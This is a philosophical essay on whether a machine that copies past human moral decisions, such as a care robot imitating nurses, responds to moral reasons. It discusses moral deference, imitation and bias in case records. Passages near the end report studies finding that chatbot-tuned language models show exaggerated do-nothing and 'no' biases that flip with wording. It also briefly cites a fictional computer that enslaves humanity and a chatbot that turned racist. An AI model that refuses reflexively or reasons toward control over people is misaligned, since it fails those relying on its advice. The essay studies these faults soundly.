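Semler also argues that an agent can take pain into account without having felt it. Somebody can know that sandpaper is rough without having touched it. Similarly, an agent that had never felt pain could know how it affects people, that they try to avoid it, and that causing it is usually wrong. We don't know what it is like to be an octopus, but we can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

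These examples are less convincing than the argument about desire. Everyone who worries about octopuses has felt some pain, and Véliz asks only for a basic sense of pleasure and pain, not experience of every kind of suffering. Semler replies that such basic experience isn't enough to understand other kinds of suffering, just as having been a little sad isn't enough to understand depression. But it might still be necessary. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative, because nobody has yet found an agent that understands morality without being conscious, and she says her opponents must explain what feeling adds.

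Véliz also has a practical concern that if people start to praise and blame algorithms, those who built and supervised them may escape responsibility for the harm the algorithms do. That concern justifies being careful in assigning responsibility, but it can't show whether a machine could act for a reason.

The copying machine fails on either view. If Véliz is right, it has no moral reasons because it feels nothing. If Semler is right, a machine without feelings could act for moral reasons, but it would need moral concepts and would have to treat considerations as counting for or against an act. The copying machine only looks for similar cases. Giving it feelings would not be enough to change what moves it. If an engineer made it feel alarm whenever a patient struggled for breath, but it still did whatever the nurse in the most similar case had done, the alarm would not affect whether it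 rang the daughter or went home.

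## Moral deference: relying on other people's judgement

The care robot rings the heart patient's daughter because a nurse once rang in a similar case. People sometimes do much the same when they adopt a moral verdict because someone else reached it, without working out why it is right. Philosophers call this moral deference. Gudmunsen accepts that his machine can make moral decisions only by deferring. He thinks this may stop it from being a moral agent, even though he believes it responds to moral reasons about as well as most people do.

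### Gudmunsen's argument about deference

We can set out his reasoning in six steps.

1. The machine acts as if what a past person did settles what is right, whatever other evidence there is.
2. That is moral deference, and the machine relies on it for every moral decision.
3. Relying on moral deference undermines autonomy.
4. An agent without autonomy cannot be responsible for what it does.
5. A moral agent must be able to be responsible.
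6. So the machine is not a moral agent.

The claim about autonomy comes from Mogensen's work on authenticity, or being true to oneself, in *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity* (2015). In a passage Gudmunsen quotes, Mogensen says authentic people live by beliefs that "give expression to the true self". Suppose a woman opposes the death penalty only because her brother does. She may be right, but her opinion reflects his character rather than hers. As the title suggests, Mogensen is not certain how valuable authenticity is.

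Gudmunsen renames authenticity "autonomy" because some of Mogensen's sources use that word and because the idea closely resembles one of Harry Frankfurt's. Frankfurt's work is about responsibility, and he thought, roughly, that people act freely when they act on desires they want to be moved by. The new name makes it look easier than it is to infer that an inauthentic agent isn't responsible. A man who mocks a new colleague because his friends are doing it is not being true to himself, but we still blame him. So an agent can be inauthentic and responsible, and Gudmunsen needs a further reason to think that the machine isn't responsible.

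At the start of the chapter, he says that the machine cannot be responsible because it depends on moral deference. In the argument itself, he says only that if moral deference undermines autonomy, the machine is not autonomous, and that a "question mark" hangs over agents that defer. He has argued only for the weaker claim, because he describes Mogensen's account without defending it against its rivals.

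### An app for moral answers

Most people readily rely on others for facts. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, uses Google Maps to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with depending on it. He then imagines an app called Google Morals. A user who wonders whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs an animal's suffering can type in the question and get the answer. Even if the app is always right, something seems wrong with depending on it.

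Alison Hills gives a more ordinary example. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat, but she begins to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor accepts this. Hills uses "pessimists" for people who think there are strong reasons not to form moral beliefs this way.

Neither the difficulty of identifying moral experts nor disagreement about morality can be the whole explanation for why moral deference troubles us more than deference on other subjects. We would need to know the moral answers already to check whether an adviser has usually been right, but Howell points out that we can't check a leading physicist's record either, and we still accept what she tells us about physics. And almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to torture people for fun, yet someone who had to look that up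 would worry us more than someone who looked up a hard moral question.

Howell also considers people who defer to their past selves. If a man with amnesia learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably believe it again. But if he has forgotten his moral views and learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, it would be odd for him to readopt that belief just because he once held it. He has no special reason to suspect his former self of lying or incompetence, so distrust doesn't explain why this seems odd.

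Howell sees little wrong with relying on others for facts, even when a fact settles what someone should do, as when a nurse asks a pharmacist how dangerous a missed dose is to decide whether she should ring the family. He is more uneasy about a person who asks a priest to weigh up values she already holds, such as honesty and respect for her parents, and most uneasy about someone who takes the values themselves from the priest. The copying machine relies on others in this last way, because it has no values of its own to weigh.

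Pessimists can accept that people should sometimes defer. Crisp (2014), in *Moral testimony pessimism*, takes pessimism to be the claim that relying on others' moral testimony is bad in one respect, but not necessarily bad overall. Howell thinks people often ought to defer, because otherwise they may do something wrong. He places the fault in the person who needs to defer, not in the act.

### Understanding and character

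Hills thinks that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is right or wrong well enough to judge new cases oneself. Hills treats it as a set of six abilities. Suppose a nurse was right to ring the daughter because the patient was in danger. Someone who understood why it was right could, in suitable circumstances:

- follow another person's explanation of why it was right
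- explain it in her own words
- conclude from the danger that ringing was right
- draw the right conclusion about a similar case from similar facts
- give the danger as the reason, if told only that ringing was right
- give the right reason in a similar case, if told only the verdict.

Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong, if the friend who told her so is right. But because she doesn't know why it is wrong, she may not see what the reason implies about wearing leather shoes.

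Gudmunsen thinks this account gives us no reason to worry about the machine, because he thinks it responds adequately to moral reasons and so has moral understanding. But when he defends its responsiveness earlier in the chapter, he says that it might not be able to "express, identify or understand" those reasons. If the matching works, the machine can reach the right verdict in familiar cases and similar ones, which covers two of the six abilities. But it takes its explanations from the record, so it can't explain a decision where nobody in the record did. It therefore has at most part of the moral understanding Hills describes.

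Howell doubts that understanding is all that matters. He imagines Ursula, who has no moral theories and is bad at explaining herself, but who reliably does the right thing, has the right feelings and gives good advice. She lacks several of the six abilities, yet Howell finds her admirable. He also imagines Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google whether causing needless pain is bad, and works out his other moral views from answers like that one. He can justify his verdicts at length, but he still seems worse off than Ursula.

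Howell concludes that deference bypasses a person's character. A generous woman gives money, is glad to give it, and believes that she should, and her action, feeling and belief support one another. A man who learns from Google Morals that he ought to give may do so but resent it. His new belief also has few connections with his other beliefs, so he is less likely to notice when they conflict. A verdict has even less to connect with in the copying machine, since none of the machine's decisions affects how it makes the next.

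Gudmunsen attributes an explanation based on "autonomy and character" to both Howell and Mogensen, but only "character" fits Howell, who rejects the explanation based on autonomy. He says a person can freely decide to ask for advice and remains free to ignore it. Everyone's actions depend on many things outside them, and if such dependence destroyed autonomy, nobody would be autonomous.

This reply works for people, but not for the copying machine, which never decided to defer and can't ignore what it finds. However, the threat to its autonomy comes from its designers giving it no alternative, which would be a problem even if they had given it rules instead of cases. Gudmunsen addresses this problem in his next chapter, arguing that designed agents cannot be autonomous unless they are designed in a particular way. He recommends that artificial moral agents should evolve.

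Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with deference, or whether anything is. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys several explanations, including that there may be no moral knowledge to pass on and that trusting others may damage one's character. Fileva (2023), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, accepts a moderate pessimism but argues that the explanations based on understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy all fail. Gudmunsen's conclusion depends on one of these disputed explanations, in a version that goes further than Mogensen's because it concerns responsibility as well as authenticity.

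### The case for deferring

Paulina Sliwa's 2012 paper "In Defense of Moral Testimony" argues that there is nothing wrong with relying on moral testimony as such. People often ask a friend whether they are being unfair to someone, especially if they suspect that anger or self-interest has affected their own judgement. Asking seems sensible, and even a sign that they take the matter seriously. If Eleanor's case troubles us, that may be because the ethics of eating meat is controversial and it is hard to know whose opinion to trust.

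Gudmunsen thinks this kind of worry doesn't apply to his machine. He argues that anyone in the record is a moral expert compared with a machine that has no moral sense, so it is as justified in deferring to them as a blind person is in relying on directions. But a blind person can ignore directions from someone who sounds drunk. The machine lacks the usual protection against bad advisers because it cannot tell them from good ones, though copying people may still be better than tossing a coin.

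David Enoch goes further than Sliwa. In *Moral Deference* he argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. If someone else is more likely to be right, deferring to them may be admirable as well as permissible, and sometimes required.

Suppose a nurse is right 80 per cent of the time about whether to ring a patient's family, a colleague is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 260 patients in every 1,000, and the colleague will be right about 180 of those. If the nurse always follows her own judgement, she will make the wrong decision for 100 more patients than if she always deferred to her colleague. She would struggle to justify this to the patients by saying that she wanted her decisions to express her true self.

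Enoch still finds something fishy about moral deference, and he explains why in terms of the moral emotions. These are usually about the particular thing that makes an act right or wrong, not about rightness or wrongness in general. A nurse who sees that her patient is frightened of his son can sympathise with the patient. If a colleague has told her only that ringing the son would be wrong, and not why, she has nothing definite to have feelings about.

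Skarsaune (2016), in *Moral Deference and Authentic Interaction*, accepts that neither autonomy nor understanding can justify exposing other people to a greater risk of wrong. But he thinks we sometimes want others to act authentically towards us even when this exposes us to that risk, and that we should then do the same for them. If the patient's son came to apologise for years of bullying, the patient might want him to have worked out for himself what he had done, even if an app could have written a better apology. The patient is less likely to care whether the decision to ring his daughter expressed anybody's character, so Skarsaune's exception gives him little reason to object to the robot in that case.

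Enoch's argument also makes it harder to claim that deference rules out responsibility. If a nurse defers because she doesn't want her own mistakes to hurt anyone, we can praise her for that, and we can blame her if she chose her adviser carelessly. The copying machine has no such concern and chooses no adviser. Its designers have that concern and choose whom it copies, and Enoch's duty would apply to them. If a robot that copies nurses makes fewer mistakes than one that follows a short list of rules, the designers have a reason to build the copying robot.

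Taking advice can also be a way of learning. According to *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), relying on moral testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and people don't gain understanding by disregarding a reliable source. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferring to a speaker from a more cooperative exchange, which it argues can produce moral understanding. Eleanor could have asked her friend *why* eating meat is wrong, objected to the answer, and formed an opinion she could defend.

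### Four users of the same record

Whether a machine defers depends on how it uses other people's decisions. We can compare four agents whose decisions about patients all derive from the same case base.

Ruth is a nurse who looks up every difficult decision in the case base and does what the closest case recommends. Tom is a nurse who studied the case base for years as a student, came to understand why the good decisions were good, and no longer consults it. The other two decision-makers are the copying machine and a trained model, which is a network that learned from the case base but keeps no copy of it.

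Suppose somebody secretly alters the record so that every nurse who rang about a patient in danger now seems to have kept quiet. Ruth may be suspicious at first, but if she sticks to her method she will stop ringing. The copying machine will stop too. Tom will keep ringing because his patients are still in danger, and so will the trained model, because nobody has changed its settings.

| Agent | Does the decision still depend on the record? | Does the agent understand why it is right? | Does it express the agent's own character? |
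|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Not necessarily | Only her wish to do right |
| Tom | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copying machine | Yes | In part, at most | No |
| Trained model | No | Depends on what it can do in new cases | Only if its settings amount to a character |

Howell's definition of deference fits this test. He says a person defers if someone else's belief gave her a belief and still sustains it. By this definition, Ruth defers and Tom doesn't, even though Tom may have begun by taking the nurses' word for everything. The trained model doesn't defer either, assuming it has beliefs at all.

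Gudmunsen uses a wider notion of deference that includes systems which learn from a supervisor's feedback, and he counts large language models as a possible borderline case. But Tom's teachers also gave him feedback. If learning from feedback were enough for deference, Tom would be deferring whenever he made a decision, and so would anyone whose parents gave them feedback. Howell's definition avoids this result. It also makes it harder for Gudmunsen to extend his conclusion from the copying machine to most other artificial systems.

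The trained model doesn't need the record, but that doesn't make it like Tom. Someone may avoid swearing in front of children only because his grandmother told him to in a letter he has long forgotten. Burning the letter wouldn't change his habit, but he has never thought about whether she was right. The model's verdicts could be like this, and we would have to find out by changing the cases. If the daughter is already in the kitchen and the model's verdict is still to ring her, it has kept the nurses' habit without grasping the point of it.

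The copying machine doesn't fit the usual definitions of deference neatly. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* defines deferring as coming to believe something merely because one discovers that someone else believes it, but a snapshot doesn't contain anyone's beliefs. Gudmunsen answers that we can defer to a gesture or a demonstration, even if nobody meant it as advice. But if a nurse goes home early to avoid an awkward phone call, her conduct doesn't show what she thought was right. Ruth would ignore that case if she knew the nurse's motive, whereas the machine would copy it.

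It may be more accurate to say that the machine defers in action. Howell gives the example of a man who wears whichever shirt his wife recommends without forming any opinion about shirts. Howell sees nothing wrong with this when it comes to clothes, but thinks it plausible that doing the same in moral matters is a problem.

The machine, then, defers in Gudmunsen's sense. On Howell's account it defers in action, but perhaps not in belief. On Mogensen's account its decisions are inauthentic, if authenticity applies to something with no self to be true to. Of the four, only Ruth clearly defers on every account, yet she is a responsible adult whom a patient could blame for following the record blindly. So deference alone doesn't explain why the machine is not responsible.

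### Learning by imitation

A defender of the machine can point out that Tom, like everyone else, began by copying. Children say sorry because adults tell them to, long before they know what an apology is for. If getting moral decisions from other people rules out moral responsiveness in a machine, it seems to rule it out in people too.

Aristotle thought that people become good by copying. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that we become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones, as people become builders by building. He then raises the objection that anyone who does just acts would seem to be just already. He answers that a person can write something grammatical by chance, or because somebody told him what to write, without knowing grammar. Similarly, a learner can do what a just person would do, but he does it *as* a just person does only if he knows what he is doing, chooses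 it for its own sake, and acts from a settled character.

A machine that copies past human moral decisions is like a pupil taking dictation. However many correct sentences the pupil writes, their correctness still depends on the person dictating. Human pupils gradually need less dictation, so the fact that people begin by copying doesn't show that a machine that only ever copies has developed as they have.

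Myles Burnyeat's influential "Aristotle on Learning to Be Good" (1980) argues that, for Aristotle, practice does more than make a learner's behaviour reliable. The learner first accepts *that* certain acts are just or noble. By doing them he comes to enjoy them, and through that enjoyment he sees for himself that they are worth doing. Explanations of *why* come later, and they only make sense to someone who has got that far. Until then, shame helps him, because he minds having acted badly before he can say what was bad about it.

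This fits Howell's account of children. He thinks they need to defer, but that deference plays a smaller part in moral development than it seems to. Adults mostly encourage some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, hoping the child will develop the right feelings. They would be disappointed if she grew up still thinking stealing was wrong only because they had said so.

Encouragement and discouragement seem more like training a network than searching for matching cases. A trained model is therefore a better candidate for something like habituation than the copying machine, whose way of deciding never changes however many cases it copies. But Burnyeat's learner feels pleasure and shame, and his upbringing works on those feelings. If a network has no such feelings, feedback may change what it does without changing what it values.

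Aristotle also thought that good feelings were not enough. In a passage Howell quotes, Aristotle compares people who have natural virtue but no understanding to a heavy body that moves without sight and falls heavily. A warm-hearted nurse who can't bear to worry anybody might keep quiet about every patient, including the one with chest pain.

### What turns copying into judgement

Giving reasons, which Hills's list emphasises, is the most obvious sign that someone no longer merely copies. When a student nurse explains in her own words why she kept a patient's secret, we have some evidence that she didn't just do what her supervisor would have done. But some people, like Ursula, judge well without being able to explain themselves. Philosophers disagree about how much reasoning moral understanding requires. Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, argues that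 those who base their moral theories on exemplars, or admirable people, can't stay neutral on the question.

A machine can produce reasons, but it is difficult to tell how much those reasons show about how the machine decides, even when a language model generates an explanation that nobody has given before. A good test would be to have the model explain one decision and check whether the explanation correctly predicts its next ten. For example, if the model's explanation for sounding an alarm is that there was danger, it should not sound the alarm when there is no danger.

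Correcting the person one learned from is stronger evidence of moral responsiveness. Suppose the senior nurse who trained Tom always discussed elderly patients with their relatives as if the patients weren't in the room. Tom did the same for a year. Then he noticed a man staring at the carpet while Tom talked to the man's daughter about her father's bladder. From then on he spoke to the patient first, and he came to think that his teacher had been wrong. Nobody had taught him this, and he changed his mind because he saw a reason that his teacher had missed.

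The copying machine might also speak to the patient first, if the record includes a nurse who made the same discovery and the machine copies her. But if the next patient best matched one of the senior nurse's cases, the machine would go back to talking over his head. The record is its only standard, so it cannot find that the record is mistaken.

A trained model has more room to do this, because its verdict can differ from one of its training examples when many others count against that example. Delphi-Hybrid, which combined a trained model with moral rules, could overturn the model's verdict when that verdict conflicted with other judgements. Tom did something comparable when he applied his existing concern for dignity to conduct he had never questioned. It would be much harder for a machine to object to something that was approved in nearly all its examples. People rarely manage that either,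 and there seems to be no reason in principle why only people could.

Burnyeat's reading suggests that Tom also had to care about what was at stake. If the man's humiliation had not bothered him, he might have noticed it with no more concern than he noticed the carpet. Whether a machine could care in this way depends on whether caring requires feeling, as Véliz thinks and Semler denies. An engineer could give the care robot an aim of protecting the patient's dignity that stayed the same whichever past case fitted best. On Semler's view that could be a start, but Véliz would say that the robot had only been given an aim and still didn't care about dignity.

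A person can care and still judge badly. An anxious son may care a great deal about his father and still bully him into taking the wrong tablets. But Tom could not have corrected his teacher without caring about the patient and recognising the patient's humiliation as a reason. That makes correction a better test than giving reasons, which a machine can copy, or caring, which can be misguided. It also fits Hills's idea, which Altepeter discusses in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, that a virtuous person is her own moral compass and doesn't merely have access to one.

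The ability to correct what one has learned would also give Gudmunsen a better basis for his conclusion than deference does. We hold Ruth responsible even though she defers, because she could see that a recorded decision was cruel and refuse to follow it. The copying machine could refuse only if someone in the record had refused first.

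## The record being copied: error, disagreement and change

The copying machine repeats people's bad decisions as well as their good ones. Suppose a nurse once kept quiet about a patient's chest pain because she thought he was making a fuss, and he died that night. If hers is the closest match to a new case, the care robot will keep quiet too. The nurse would probably remember that patient and call for help sooner the next time. The robot will repeat her mistake whenever the same snapshot comes up, and if a company sells ten thousand robots with the same case base, they will all repeat it.

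Gudmunsen judges the machine by whether it does as well as the average person, but an average doesn't show who suffers from the mistakes. If a hundred nurses each misjudge one patient in a hundred, they will mostly misjudge different kinds of patient. A robot that always mishandles one particular kind could have the same error rate, and a patient of that kind would have no chance of better treatment.

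### Excusable mistakes and lucky successes

Some wrong decisions are nobody's fault. Suppose the pharmacy told a nurse that her patient's heart tablets were vitamins, so she kept his secret when he stopped taking them. If the snapshot contains the facts of the case but not what she believed, it shows a nurse keeping quiet about a man who had given up his heart medicine. When the robot's own patient stops taking heart tablets, the robot knows from the label what they are for, but it finds her case and keeps quiet too. The nurse would have decided differently if she had known what the robot knows.

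The designers could avoid this by storing what each person believed and having the robot compare those beliefs with its own information. They would then need to find out what people believed, which people's conduct often doesn't reveal.

Other decisions are right but made for a bad reason. Suppose a nurse rings the daughter of a man in real danger because she enjoys passing on bad news. If the robot copies her, its patient's daughter arrives in time. But it is unclear what "acting for the same reasons" would mean here. If it means sharing the nurse's motive, the robot would have to enjoy passing on bad news, which nobody would want even if it were possible. If it means only that the same fact counts in favour of both calls, the nurse and the robot have the same normative reason. But the nurse didn't act on that reason, so the robot can't learn to respond to it by copying her.

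Her motive also makes her riskier to copy, because matches are not exact. A nurse who rings because of the danger would not ring if the danger were small enough, so her call is some evidence about patients slightly better off than hers. The nurse who enjoys bad news would ring anyway, so if the robot's patient is in a little less danger, though still within the designers' margin, her call is no evidence that ringing is still right. Her other decisions might reveal her motive, since she would also have rung about the man who skipped a vitamin. But the machine only looks for a matching situation and never compares one nurse's decisions with each other.

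### Copying the majority

Instead of relying on a single case, the robot could find the five closest matches and do what most of those people did. Suppose there are two options, each person has the same probability *p* of choosing the right one, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least three of the five are right is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five of them are right. If *p* is 0.7, they are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to about 0.84. If *p* is 0.4, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, for a total of about 0.32. Using more matches widens the gap between the two totals.

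| Chance that each person is right | One match | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 32% | 15% |

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics of majority voting in juries and assemblies. A majority vote is more reliable than the individual voters if they are right more than half the time, and less reliable if they are wrong more than half the time. The snapshots of past decisions don't show who was right, so they can't be used to determine which case applies to the machine.

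The assumption of independence fails when nurses share a prejudice. Suppose they tend to think that patients who speak little English exaggerate their pain. One patient in five speaks little English, and a nurse judges these cases correctly only 10 per cent of the time. She is right about everyone else 85 per cent of the time, so her overall accuracy is still 70 per cent (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.1). But the majority of five is now right in only 78 per cent of cases instead of 84, and adding more matches can never raise that above 80 per cent.

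The patients who speak little English are worse off when the robot follows the majority of nurses than if it had copied one nurse at random. A random nurse would have treated them properly one time in ten, but the majority does so less than one time in a hundred, because the other nurses outvote the occasional one who takes them seriously.

Nurses can also make the same mistake because they had the same teacher or used the same handbook. If the designers added the robot's decisions to the case base, some of the five votes would come from the robot's earlier copies of nurses' decisions.

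### Disagreement between people

The Moral Machine experiment produced one of the largest records of moral choices. Edmond Awad and colleagues, who published the results in *Nature* in 2018, asked visitors to a website whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas tested nine preferences, including whether to spare people or pets, more lives or fewer, the young or the old, and pedestrians obeying the law or those breaking it. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* later used the same nine preferences to compare models with people.

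Across the world, people tended to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. But when the researchers grouped countries by their answers, they found a much weaker preference for the young in a largely Asian and Middle Eastern cluster than elsewhere. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

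Most of these differences are in the strength of a preference, not its direction, so a majority vote would often give the same answer everywhere. They matter more when preferences conflict, for instance when the older people are the ones obeying the law. The designers would have to decide whether a car in Osaka should copy decisions made in Ohio. If they treat the country as a relevant feature, the car follows local opinion, including local prejudice; otherwise it mostly follows whoever contributed the most cases, and the visitors to the website were disproportionately young men.

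People can also agree on troubling preferences. Participants tended to spare people of higher social status, which hardly anyone would defend as a moral principle. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out choosing between victims by personal features such as age and sex, so a car that copied the majority's preferences would have broken the commission's guidelines.

### Disagreement within one person

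People also disagree with themselves. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers which of two invented patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. For the larger of their two studies, they recruited 82 people and analysed responses from the 52 who answered at least half the questions. The patients differed in years of life they would gain, time spent waiting, number of elderly dependants, weight and how many hours they could work afterwards. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

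People gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the three easy repeated pairs, and between 86 and 88 per cent of the time on the three controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to each of the six pairs. If someone gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time and varies at random, her answers on two occasions will differ about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A case base with one entry for each decision wouldn't show whether the recorded answer was her usual one.

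Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On all three controversial pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. On one pair, the averages were 13.7 and 9.1 seconds. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then used those weights to score the two patients. People changed their minds more often when the scores were close.

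This makes the problem less serious than prejudice, because a robot that copied an unusual answer would mostly be choosing between patients whom that person considered roughly equally deserving. But it could still be unfair, because two patients with identical claims might get opposite decisions if their cases matched answers the person gave on different days.

Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With one method, two models of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and models of two different people about 73 per cent. But the 80 per cent figure partly reflects how little a model can learn from 60 answers. When the answers came from a simulated decision-maker who never wavered, the models still agreed only 89 per cent of the time. So perhaps half of the disagreement between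 models of the same person came from the modelling.

The participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, and transplant doctors may be more consistent. Still, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a surgeon whose hospital woke him at 3 a.m. to choose which of his patients would get a kidney. He had a few minutes to decide and no time to look at their charts. If his decision went into a case base, a machine might later copy it even with all the charts available.

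### Biases added by language models

An engineer building a care robot today might use a language model to read the recorded cases and choose between conflicting ones, but the model could add faults of its own. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's. Its first study gave 285 Americans and four models 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which are all old by now.

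In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most also had a bias towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for a later study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit and asked about both doing something and not doing it. People's answers showed an average gap of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", while the four models' gaps ranged from 9.8 to 33.7. A robot with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether to ring the daughter and when asked whether to keep her father's secret, so its decision would depend on which question the engineer had written.

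The last study compared three versions of Llama to find the source of these biases. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. An earlier version without that training had neither, and nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This is mildly encouraging for a machine that copies people, since Centaur was trained on what people did and avoided faults that appeared in the model trained to give answers people liked. But avoiding those two biases doesn't show that Centaur's moral decisions were good.

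*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that language models' responses could shift when researchers only changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Xu, Zhu and Yan, in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, ran 50,400 trials on nine models and found significant biases in dilemmas involving protected attributes. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reported on a study in which models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimate those of other countries. A robot that used such a model to guess what mattered to a patient from a non-Western country might copy the wrong nurse, even from an excellent record.

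### A clerk in a slaveholding society

In the early 1740s John Woolman, a young Quaker, was working in a shop in New Jersey. His employer sold an enslaved woman and told him to write the bill of sale. Woolman wrote it, but he told his employer and the buyer that he thought keeping slaves was inconsistent with Christianity. When another man later asked him for a similar document, he refused.

Now imagine a copying machine in Woolman's job, with a case base of decisions made in the colonies up to that time.

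1. Almost every clerk in the record who received such a request wrote the document.
2. So almost all the machine's closest matches are clerks who wrote it.
3. So the machine writes it too, and keeps doing so for as long as most clerks do.
4. An agent that responds adequately to moral reasons could have recognised the case against slavery.
5. So the machine does not respond adequately to moral reasons.

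Gudmunsen can reply that he asks only for typical human performance, and that typical clerks wrote the document, so if the machine fails, they do too. But many people who accepted slavery later turned against it, often because of arguments about facts they already knew, so they had a capacity they hadn't been using. The machine would change its conduct only after enough of the people it copied had changed theirs, so it could have followed the movement against slavery but not helped to start it.

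A defender might also reply that the record includes dissenters such as Woolman, whom the machine could have copied. Suppose one clerk in a hundred refused. A machine that copied a randomly chosen match would refuse one request in a hundred, regardless of what was requested, so it would hardly be taking up the dissenters' cause. If it followed the majority of five randomly chosen matches, it would refuse about one request in 100,000.

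Enslaved people rejected slavery, many by running away. But Gudmunsen's snapshots include the role of the person deciding, so a machine doing a clerk's job would search for decisions made by clerks. It would almost never match those of enslaved people, who had the best evidence against slavery.

To side with the dissenters, the machine needs a way to identify them. It could prefer recent decisions, but in the southern United States around 1900, that rule would have led it to copy officials who stopped black citizens from voting instead of those who had registered them a generation earlier. It could prefer people who acted against their own interests. That rule favours Woolman, who risked annoying his employer, over merchants who made money from the trade, but it also favours fanatics who give up everything for a terrible cause. Or it could prefer decisions that later generations approved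 of, but nobody in 1740 could have known which those would be.

A different standard for matching cases might do better. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery. They asked readers whether they would want to be seized and sold themselves, and saw no more right to enslave black people than to enslave white people. If the machine's designers had left race out of the relevant features, the request for a bill of sale would also have matched cases in which somebody abducted a white colonist, which people treated as a serious crime. The machine would have found matching cases with opposite responses, and if it reported such conflicts, it might have given someone a good argument against slavery.

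So a machine with that record could have contributed to the case if its designers had left out race. But the designers would then have made the crucial moral decision themselves, and few in a slaveholding society would have made it.

### Choosing better people to copy

The designers could restrict the record to exemplary people. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks we can identify such people through admiration that survives reflection, so the designers wouldn't need a theory of what makes someone good. But people admire those their society has taught them to admire. In 1790 far more Americans would have named George Washington, who owned slaves, than Woolman. Admirable people also have faults. A nurse who is wonderful with dying patients may be short with their families. The designers would have to choose among her decisions, so they would need to know which were right.

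The machine could learn whom to copy by copying, because a large record would include many occasions on which people decided whose advice to take. But a way of selecting people that is copied from the record will share the record's faults. In colonial New Jersey, it would have led the machine to the people whom slaveholders trusted.

### Correcting for ignorance and bias

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct people's decisions instead of discarding them. They suggest that a machine could predict what people would decide if they were informed, rational and impartial. They model this on Justice Thurgood Marshall's argument that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

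They propose a different method for each source of error. To measure the effect of ignorance, they would give participants different amounts of information and see how their answers changed. To measure confusion, they would compare choices between patients who differ in three, six or nine features. To reduce bias, they would hide features such as race, which most of their participants agreed should not affect who gets a kidney. Since a postcode can reveal race, they would also check whether otherwise similar black and white patients were equally likely to be chosen, and adjust the machine if they weren't.

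This corrects people's decisions using principles they already accept, so it does not impose an outside standard on them. It could help the patients who speak little English, because most nurses would be dismayed to learn that they took these patients less seriously and would want the robot to do better. But it depends on people disowning their prejudices. If someone had asked white colonists in 1740 which features should affect how the law treated a person, many would have listed race.

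Correction is also harder when people waver, because a researcher has to decide which of a participant's answers about a controversial pair reflect her real view. Discarding quick answers would not have made the answers in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study more consistent. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit it may be hard to distinguish confusion from a reasonable response to a more complicated case.

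They claim only that their machine would provide evidence about what is really right, and they want it to advise doctors rather than replace them. A care robot that acted on the corrected predictions would sometimes do what nobody in the record had done, which might be an improvement but would no longer be copying.

### Adding principles

Designers might instead add principles that override bad decisions. The philosopher Marcus Arvan doubts that this would easily avoid the faults of human conduct, and he describes a trilemma in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*.

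- If designers give a machine principles with a strict meaning, it will apply them in ways people find inhuman. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot saves a detective from a car crash instead of a child because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower.
- If they let the machine interpret the principles, it may find a monstrous interpretation. The central computer in the same film decides that protecting humanity from harm means enslaving it.
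- If they have the machine learn from human behaviour, it will learn people's faults too. Arvan cites a Microsoft chatbot that was producing racist language within a day.

The copying machine has the last of these problems, though in a milder form than Arvan expects from machines that learn. He thinks a powerful system would magnify human failings. A machine that only copies can do nothing worse than what somebody did in a similar situation, but that is a weak guarantee because people have done terrible things.

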